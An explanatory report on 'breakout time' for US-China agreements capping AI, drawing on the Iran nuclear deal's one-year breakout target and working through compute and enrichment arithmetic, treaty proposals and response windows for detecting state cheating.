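# Breakout time and the stability of international agreements that cap AI

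## What an AI cap limits and why the time to break it matters

An AI cap is an agreed upper limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on the chips, training or research used to make them. Most people who propose a cap want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) before someone knows how to control it. Others worry more about war, mass unemployment, or a rival state building it first. No two countries have such a cap in force. Nearly every proposal starts with the United States and China, whose companies lead AI development by a wide margin.

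Even if the two governments agree to stop and do so, each still has data centers full of chips, engineers who know the methods, and its best existing systems saved on disk. Each will therefore want to know how long the other would need to exceed the limit, and whether anyone would notice before it was too late. The time needed to exceed the limit is called breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. A cap can survive slow inspections and diplomatic delays if breakout time is ten years, but inspections seem to serve little purpose if it is ten days.

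### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, plus a fairly short program that applies them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A training run is one complete session in which computers adjust the weights step by step, using an enormous amount of text and other data. The main run is followed by post-training, which is usually much shorter and improves the model at particular work such as coding or long reasoning. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

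Weights are a file, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it. A state that steals the weights of a forbidden model, or secretly keeps a set it should have deleted, therefore avoids the computing needed to train one. Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement should stop development before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to police the running of models as well as their training, which is much more intrusive.

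In AI, "compute" means computing capacity, in practice the specialised chips on which developers train and run models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls access to compute the most important ingredient for developing AI. Researchers often count it in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation and 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about thirty models had done so, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of the same draft agreement. Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI.

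Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given capability needs, and it improves each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability fall by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after about two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP matches what once took 10^25.

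### What a cap can limit, and what it leaves free

The most direct cap is on capability itself. The parties agree that no system may exceed a certain level on certain tests. This cap is attractive because it targets what people fear. But it leaves every party free to accumulate chips and improve its methods while staying just below the limit, so the time needed to exceed it may be very short. A party could also break the cap by accident and learn of it afterwards, because a system can't be tested until it exists and developers can't reliably predict when in training a dangerous ability will appear.

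A limit on the size of training runs avoids that problem by setting a number in advance, which inspectors can compare with the chips in a building and the hours they ran. The limit does not cover better algorithms, better data, or techniques that use more compute when the model is answering a question than when it is learning, all of which can produce a stronger model from a run of the same size. A party could therefore comply fully and still have a markedly stronger model every year.

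Chips are easier to count than FLOP because they are physical objects and come through a narrow supply chain, in which Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines TSMC uses. A cap on holdings can limit either how many chips a country owns or how many anyone may gather outside an inspected site. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled their chips and the factories behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to make superintelligence. If the chips stay in place under inspection, a government that expels the inspectors could use them immediately. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own draft, which leaves the chips in place, and answer that strong verification and the will to enforce should be enough, but that depends on the enforcers acting quickly.

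Finally, a treaty can also limit research. Without that limit, the yearly factor of three keeps weakening any numerical cap in the treaty. A research cap leaves existing models and chips in use, which makes it less disruptive in one sense, but knowledge is harder to track than hardware. Scher and colleagues are encouraged that few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It also makes safety harder to assess, because outsiders judge whether a system is dangerous partly from what researchers publish about it.

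### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in human extinction, and the agreement they drafted in November 2025 is accordingly a halt. It could last for decades. It uses three of the four limits together, on training, chips and research, and its numbers come up again and again in this debate:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
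| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval; inspectors monitor the run and can pause it |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are low enough that nobody could again train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The further the cap is below the danger threshold (the level of capability the agreement exists to prevent), the longer a cheat would take to get from one to the other.

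The cluster limit fits the training limits well because a large training run on one legal cluster would be slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly as much as the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps half that in practice, so sixteen would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A cheat could go much faster by linking a hundred such clusters, which is presumably one reason the draft restricts research on methods for spreading a training run over many sites.

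The United States and China would run the scheme through an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and a technical body under the Council would carry out inspections. Many of the scheme's rules set deadlines. A state has five days to respond to an inquiry about its conduct. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change a key threshold for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. Responses to a violation range from extra monitoring and sanctions to, in extreme cases, narrow cyber or military strikes on the facility. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and the others may use that time to ensure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. MIRI notes that this would require the departing state's cooperation, which a state bent on breakout presumably would not give.

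### AI 2040: Plan A

The second proposal allows more AI and follows a timetable. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario of how the next decade and a half could go if the American government made good choices. The *AI 2040* announcement describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have come without intervention. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers," and the scenario includes a great deal of growth.

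In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, gives the fullest short account of the terms. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They find existing chips through customer records and the visibility of large data centers, and move all the chips to sites that the other side's auditors can enter. The deal caps AI capability, and both countries raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount while existing companies keep training models below it. In 2035 they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. They then put huge numbers of these expert-level systems to work, under guard, on making AI trustworthy, and lift the pause in 2040 once they are satisfied with the solution.

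Plan A does not assume that either side is honest. Its forecasters estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, then suppose that each government has hidden the remaining 1.5 percent and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to impose terms that rivals can no longer undo. This estimate comes from a model with many debatable inputs, and nobody has been able to test it. But the plan depends heavily on it, because the whole program has to finish before a hidden project reaches that lead.

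Better methods would shorten that decade, because anyone with a small hidden stock of chips could use every published improvement. The scenario therefore gets most of its progress from adding compute in monitored sites, and AI Futures Project says that it includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. It does not forbid researchers to share ideas. When a reader urged such a ban, the project replied that it would probably damage the public's ability to assess AI risks, but was open to one if there were enough political will and someone found a way to reduce the harms. MIRI's draft tries to halt algorithmic progress for as long as necessary, while Plan A lets it continue slowly and tries to finish sooner.

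### Where governments stand

No government is negotiating anything like either plan, but Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other. On September 25, 2026, the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching texts from both capitals. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen, he announced one point of substance, that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).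 Xi Jinping had asked there for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

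Britain's position is somewhere in between. In September its government rejected a request from more than seventy members of Parliament to ban superintelligence (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). By November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was speaking of a tipping point and promising to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at the G20 summit of November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). His proposed guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, cover human oversight, incident reporting, independent checks and protection against misuse, but do not include a cap.

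Bessent made the plainest official statement against a pause on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, points out that this can be read hopefully, since Chinese cooperation might change the calculation, or as a sign that nothing would. Taken literally, the objection concerns China's conduct rather than the merits of a pause, and verification is meant to address such objections.

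### The condition a cap has to meet

An agreement that depends on catching cheats can work only if the detection delay and the implementation delay, added together, are shorter than the breakout time. The detection delay runs from the start of a violation until the other parties find it and accept the finding. The implementation delay runs from then until their response takes effect, whether that response is a cut in chip supplies or a strike on a data center. During both delays, the violator keeps moving towards the danger threshold or a decisive lead.

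## Breakout time and latency in nuclear arms control

Nuclear negotiators have worked for decades under the same condition, that detecting a violation and responding to it must take less time than completing it. They put numbers on these times and debated them in public. They designed the Iran agreement around one such number, a breakout time of one year, and the agreement later collapsed.

### Latency, breakout and sneak-out

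A state has nuclear latency if it has the plants and trained people to build a nuclear weapon quickly but has not decided to build one. Japan is the usual example. Latency alone does not violate the Nonproliferation Treaty, because the machines that make fuel for power stations can also make the core of a bomb. Some theorists argue that latency deters enemies much as an arsenal would. American intelligence agencies put Iran in this category in 2007, judging that it had learned how to build a bomb but had not decided to build one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

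If such a state decides to build, it can use the plants that inspectors already visit or secret ones. Nuclear specialists usually reserve the word "breakout" for the open route, in which a state abandons its promises and openly makes bomb material as fast as it can. Glaser (2008), *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, defines the term this way. Nuclear specialists call the secret route "sneak-out". In the AI debate, "breakout" covers both routes.

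By 2014, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants for the United Nations, had found six states in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. Acton (2014) pointed out in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* that all six had worked in secret, and none had openly seized material that inspectors were watching. Iran hid its plant at Natanz until others revealed it in 2002. It resumed tunneling into a mountain near Qom in 2006 and declared that site only in 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to expose it. Acton called the American focus on breakout "misplaced" and wanted negotiators to make concessions on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in exchange for more access. For example, inspectors would take environmental samples anywhere the public can go and interview scientists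 without minders present.

Albright (2014) disagreed in testimony to Congress two weeks later. He argued that the belief that Iran would choose secret sites came largely from the 2007 intelligence estimate, written when Iran had few declared centrifuges and was building a secret plant. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges at declared sites. In Acton's six cases, states may also have avoided their declared plants because inspectors were good at watching them. If so, the cases are evidence for keeping strict limits at declared plants.

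Both men agreed that secret plants are a real danger, and centrifuges make them easy to hide. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) cites an estimate by the analyst Marvin Miller that a plant able to make 25 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year would draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square meters, the area of two tennis courts. Centrifuges run under vacuum, so a leak mostly lets air in, and very little uranium escapes for inspectors to find.

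### The significant quantity and the time to detect a loss

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing nuclear material matters. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent, and weapon designers want about 90 percent. At 90 percent, about 27.8 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

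Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a bomb can be made with less material than the significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Cochran and his colleagues had argued for cutting the IAEA's figures for bomb-ready material by a factor of about eight. The significant quantity determines how often inspectors must visit. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the IAEA is already short of money.

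The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming that the rest of the bomb is ready and tested. From these times it derives goals for how quickly inspectors should notice a large theft. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists the goals as follows, with longer ones allowed where the agency has satisfied itself that a state has no secret program:

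| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran found the first row puzzling. A month is longer than the state needs, so a theft could succeed before the goal required anyone to detect it. A goal of ten days would not help much, because the agency's staff could not write a report and get it through their own board to the Security Council in that time, let alone leave time for diplomacy. The goals cover the detection delay and leave almost no time for the implementation delay. If neither delay can shrink much further, the remaining option is to slow the violation itself, which the negotiators with Iran tried to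 do.

### How much work a bomb takes

In early 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry said he aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). By breakout time he meant the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier isotope collects at the wall. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers link many of them in a cascade. Feed goes in, and two streams come out: the enriched product, and a depleted waste called tails. To compare machines, engineers need a measure of effort that does not depend on which gas happens to be inside, and the physicist Paul Dirac supplied it in 1941. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, he gave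 every mixture a value, and counted a machine's work as the value it adds. For a mixture in which a fraction x is uranium-235, the value per kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

This is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. The work needed to turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails is then

Work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

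and the result comes in separative work units, or SWU. Since no uranium disappears, F = P + W, and the same balance holds for the uranium-235 alone, so that F = P (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W).

Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. One significant quantity, 27.8 kg at this enrichment, takes about 5,360 SWU. The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, rounds this to 5,000.

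### The one-year target

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union, limited every term in this calculation. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists the main limits. Iran could keep 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and enrich with 5,060 of them for ten years. For fifteen years it could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas and could not enrich above 3.67 percent.

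Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes 5,360 separative work units (SWU). An IR-1 centrifuge does at best about 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would need a little under 13 months. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives a breakout time of one year for 5,060 centrifuges, 10 months for 6,104, and 6.8 months for the 9,000 that were running in October 2015.

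The permitted stockpile shortens this somewhat. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and with the same tails, each kilogram at 3.67 percent already represents 4.7 SWU of enrichment. Iran would therefore start with about 950 SWU already done and need roughly ten and a half months for the rest. However, the Washington Institute found that IR-1s had been averaging between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and at 0.75 the time rises to 14 months. Rearranging the machines, breakages and waste would all add time. One year is a reasonable middle estimate in a range that depends on how well the old IR-1s would run.

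The limits on enrichment level and on stocks matter as much as the number of machines because most of the work comes early. The table assumes tails of 0.3 percent throughout, 5,060 machines at 1 SWU a year, enough starting material at each level, and no time lost in rearranging them:

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Work left for one significant quantity | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
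| Natural uranium | None | 5,360 SWU | Almost 13 months |
| 5 percent | 71 percent | 1,540 SWU | Under 4 months |
| 20 percent | 90 percent | 510 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 98 percent | 130 SWU | 9 days |

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes almost all the work needed to reach 90 percent, because the early stages process far more material than the later ones. In a Pakistani plant design meant for Libya, which Glaser analyzed, the first stage must process 311 kg of natural uranium to yield 32 kg at 3.5 percent. The next stage reduces this to 4.6 kg at 20 percent, and the last two to 1.5 kg at 60 percent and 1 kg at 90 percent. Glaser finds that 68 percent of the work is done by the 3.5 percent stage, 91 percent by the 20 percent stage and 98 percent by the 60 percent stage. These shares are close to those in the table, though his tails assays differ.

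So breakout time also falls steeply near the threshold in the nuclear case, although the centrifuges get no faster. A state does not need to rebuild its plant to exploit this. Glaser simulated a state that feeds its 3.5 percent enriched uranium back through unaltered cascades. The first pass reaches 16 percent and the second 91 percent, and each cascade adjusts to its new task within days. This wastes a lot of material, but about 2,000 old centrifuges could make more than 100 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year if the stock of low-enriched uranium were large enough. The deal limited Iran's stock to 203 kg, about a quarter of what one bomb would need. Before the deal, Iran had 7,154 kg at 3.67 percent and 196 kg at nearly 20 percent, by the Washington Institute's count.

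### What experts disputed, and what the estimate left out

Some of the disagreement was about which machines to count. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* puts Iran's breakout time for 2016 to 2019 at eight months instead of twelve. Iran had put about 1,000 newer IR-2m centrifuges into storage, and the institute assumed that Iran would reinstall them early in a breakout, while American officials assumed that it would not. Each IR-2m does perhaps three to five times the work of an IR-1, so the assumption changes the estimate by several months. Iran did reinstall them fairly quickly after 2018, which favors the institute's figure. The Washington Institute had warned before the deal that leaving Iran's research centrifuges in operation would also shorten breakout time.

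The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because limits on newer centrifuges would loosen after the first decade. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that a fully compliant Iran would be about 10 weeks from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in year 13, and less than 3 weeks by year 16. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's unpublished enrichment plan, estimated four months for year 13, a third of the original target.

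Other omissions made the danger look closer than it was. Once Iran had enough enriched uranium for a bomb, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. Former American officials thought this would take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association, and an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and two years for the whole weapon. A state is also unlikely to accept sanctions and perhaps war for a single untested bomb, and each further bomb requires more uranium, which gives others more time to act. However, the later steps are easier to hide, because inspectors have much less to watch once the uranium has left the centrifuge halls. This is a good reason to base the timing of a response on when Iran could have enough uranium, even if the bomb is still a year away.

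The one-year figure did not cover secret plants. The deal relied on detecting those through more reporting and a right to timely inspections at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that a hidden program would need its own plant to convert uranium as well as one to enrich it. Others had also exposed Iran's earlier secret plants long before they could operate. Inspectors therefore had several chances to find a hidden program. Nobody could turn those chances into a number of months, though, so the public debate was mostly about the declared plants, where breakout time could be estimated.

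Finally, breakout time measures a state's capability and leaves out its intentions. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, testified in 2012 that Iran's choices followed "a cost-benefit approach". If so, a government can also make a bomb less likely by changing the costs and benefits, without changing the breakout estimate.

### From the deal to the strikes

Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 deal raised it to about twelve months. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In January 2019, when Iran was still fully implementing the deal, the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, estimated its breakout time at close to a year.

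Iran began to exceed the limits in May 2019, in steps, and told the IAEA before each one. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. Iranian officials said they would reverse these steps if the other parties met their commitments. Iran did not reverse them, and it went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days.

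In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. Inspectors, who had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, lost access to the bombed sites and have not regained it. By November 2025 the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium there (Associated Press, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, via Castanet). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and the sites were among its targets.

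The most recent authoritative account of Iran's nuclear program is the IAEA's report of November 13, 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors cannot verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. They are supposed to check the stock every month, and by then they had missed seventeen checks. At about 42 kg per significant quantity, the 60 percent uranium would be enough for ten bombs. Nobody from the agency has seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing started, and that the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether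 it contains nuclear material.

Estimating breakout time requires knowing the size of the stock and the number of working centrifuges, and inspectors can now confirm neither. The strikes may well have lengthened Iran's breakout time, since uranium enriched to 60 percent is of limited use to a state without centrifuges. But enriching it further to make one bomb's worth would take only 130 SWU. Perhaps 30 or 40 newer centrifuges could do that in a year, and a hall small enough to house them could be almost anywhere.

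### Whether the window or the will failed

The response window was intact when the deal began to fail. In 2018 Iran was about a year from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, or eight months by a stricter count, and inspectors were in place. The United States withdrew that year without having caught Iran in a dash for the bomb. Iran later broke the limits openly, so the detection delay was close to zero and the other parties had years to respond. They responded with sanctions and talks but never agreed on terms that would bring both countries back. This suggests that the window closed because the parties had already lost the will to keep the deal.

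The breakout window may still have contributed to the deal's failure. Critics attacked the deal partly because the twelve-month breakout time would last only a decade, and a limit that everyone expects to loosen is harder to defend at home from the start. A longer or more permanent window might have had more supporters in Washington, but it would presumably have been harder to obtain from Tehran, which had refused to dismantle any centrifuges when Acton wrote in 2014.

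Iran never attempted the breakout that the year of warning was meant to cover, so nobody knows whether a year would have been enough for several governments to agree on a response, or whether inspectors would have found a secret plant in time. Iran's case does show that a short breakout time need not lead to a breakout. For years Iran was months, then weeks, away from having a bomb's worth of uranium, and there is no public evidence that it went on to build a weapon.

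Iran's adversaries attacked anyway, and so lost their best source of information, the inspections. Iran now accuses them of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. It says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Inspectors need the consent of the state they inspect, and a state that expects their findings to guide the next attack has good reason to refuse. MIRI's draft agreement on AI also relies on inspectors and keeps military strikes as a last resort, so it would have the same problem after the first strike.

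## Defining breakout time for an AI agreement

American officials could give Iran's breakout time as a single number because they had specified the centrifuges and uranium Iran would start with, how it would use them, and an endpoint of 25 kg of uranium-235. An estimate for AI also has to specify the starting resources, their use, and the endpoint. The choice of endpoint can change the estimate from hours to years.

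### The starting state, the effort and the end point

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from a given starting state, with a given effort, to a stated end point.

The starting state is everything the violator has when the violation begins. This includes the models the violator may lawfully keep, its chips, its engineers, stored knowledge such as code, training data and records of past runs, and anything it has already hidden. A party can improve its starting state without breaking any rule, for instance by buying chips that the cap does not count, so estimates of breakout time go out of date.

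Effort is how much of this the violator commits and how far secrecy slows it down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. It assumes that a lab working at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing into research on stronger models, 5 percent into safety, and 45 percent into serving customers. A government in a hurry could cut off the customers and use their share for research. The paper also assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of research, so the extra computing would speed up research by a little under 40 percent.

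The end point is where the clock stops, and people who want a cap for different reasons will choose different ones.

### One violation, four end points

Suppose two states agree to train nothing above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. One of them has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the leading data centers had in mid-2024 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). At half their theoretical speed, these chips perform 5 × 10^19 operations a second. Assume that the rival's best model, unchanged since the agreement began, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods do not improve. A system able to do all AI research without human help would take ten times as much compute to train, and its owner would need another year to turn it into a decisive lead. These inputs are guesses, chosen for round numbers. Breakout time starts when the hidden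 chips begin training.

| End point | Training needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cap | 10^24 FLOP | Under 6 hours |
| Overtaking the rival's frozen frontier | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Almost 4 months |
| Full automation of AI research | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | A little over 3 years |
| A usable decisive lead | 5 × 10^27 FLOP, then a year of use | A little over 4 years |

The moment a violator passes the cap is a poor end point for measuring breakout time. No government could respond within six hours, and the violator at that point has nothing more dangerous than the models everyone already has.

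Overtaking the rival matters more, but how much depends on whether a temporary lead is useful. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader after 12 months. If the leader waits out the full 36 months of the pause, it is still the first to reach a model that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because the follower had been copying much of its progress from the leader and has nobody to copy once it is ahead. Gan therefore treats overtaking as a loss only where the follower could use its lead before the leader reaches that model. Between two countries at the same level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so the breakout time to overtaking is zero. For that case Gan measures the time to a lead of a stated size, such as the first twelve months of full-speed progress.

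MIRI's researchers fear superintelligence, whoever builds it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore uses the term "ASI breakout" (artificial superintelligence) for something nobody may achieve even once. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone has a system that could automate AI research, because that system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. The relevant line for them is therefore the three-year one. A general who worries mainly about losing a war might accept the four-year line, but that would be risky because nobody can say with much confidence how long the next step takes after full automation.

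### No significant quantity for AI

The three-year figure rests on a guess that automating AI research takes ten times as much training as the models at the frozen frontier. If it takes three times as much, the violator needs 11 months, and if it takes thirty times as much, nine and a half years. This range is much wider than the one debated for Iran, where experts argued over whether breakout time was eight months or twelve.

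There is no agreed quantity, of compute or anything else, that marks an AI model as dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can dispute whether 25 kg is the right figure, but physics determines how much material a given bomb design needs and how much work it takes to enrich it. As Scher and colleagues concede, nobody has such a figure for AI training, and better algorithms would keep lowering it anyway. FLOP can therefore measure how much work a violator has done, but not how much a dangerous model requires.

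Stocks are also harder to account for in AI. Inspectors can detect the theft of uranium by weighing the remaining stock, but copying model weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage to find.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests that governments could in principle restrict dangerous abilities directly, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help or do a large share of today's mental work. Breakout time would then have a meaningful endpoint. But Finke acknowledges that nobody knows how to specify such ability levels in a way that would withstand developers' attempts to get around them. Until someone does, estimates of breakout time should be given as ranges, and a cautious party will plan around the short end.

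### The condition and the response window

Write B for breakout time, D for the detection delay and L for the implementation delay. A response arrives in time if

D + L < B

Subtracting L from both sides gives

D < B − L

The right-hand side is the response window, the time inspectors have to find a violation and convince everyone of it while the other parties can still respond in time. If overtaking takes 116 days, as in the example, and the other parties need 30 days to act, the window is 86 days. If they need 120 days, the window is negative, and even perfect inspections would find the violation too late.

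B and D have to be measured from the same day. Under MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters, the state in the example broke the agreement when it hid its chips, perhaps years before it began training. An agreement that forbids an early step gives inspectors more time to notice a violation, even if it doesn't slow the violator down. This is a good argument for limiting chips as well as training.

L depends on what the response is. Gan considers a leader that responds by restarting its own research, which it has to do before the follower passes it. Under his version of the condition, a leader can also be safe because the pause is about to end. If only two months remain, a cheat who needs six cannot overtake the leader before it is free to resume research. A response meant to stop the violator, such as a strike on its data center, has a stricter deadline because it has to come before the model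 is finished, after which copies of the weights may be anywhere.

The condition must hold for each party separately. A leader and a follower start from different states and so have different breakout times, and an agreement may leave enough time to catch one but not the other.

### Gap, lead and takeoff

People often use one country's lead in AI over another as a stand-in for breakout time. That lead can be measured in two ways. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best model is on a given date, and the calendar lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

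In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research would close the same six-month lead in 4.4 months. A treaty that based its inspection schedule on the calendar lead would be too strict with the first follower and too lax with the second.

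Breakout time depends on takeoff speed, the violator's starting state and its effort. Takeoff speed is how fast AI would improve without restrictions. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months to get from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses scientists in every field. A violator working in secret with a small share of the chips would take longer, and one that started halfway would need less time.

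### The stages of a breakout

A violator has to obtain computing power and methods, train a model, and use it to gain power over others. Some of these stages can overlap. If engineers improve their methods while builders put up the data center, the two stages together take only as long as the slower one. If construction takes 12 months, research on methods 8, training 1 and putting the model to use 12, breakout takes 25 months rather than 33. It could take less, since large data centers come into service one building at a time and training can begin in the first.

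For a violator without chips in place, getting computing power is usually the slow part. The American sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, enough for around a million homes. Once a building is finished, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for fitting it out, installing the chips and connecting them. A violator that already has a running data center avoids these delays.

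The minimum training time is the FLOP required divided by the combined speed of the chips, so it can be very short with enough chips. The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take just over a week on the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for xAI's Colossus 2 data center. Training is therefore unlikely to determine the minimum breakout time for a well-equipped state.

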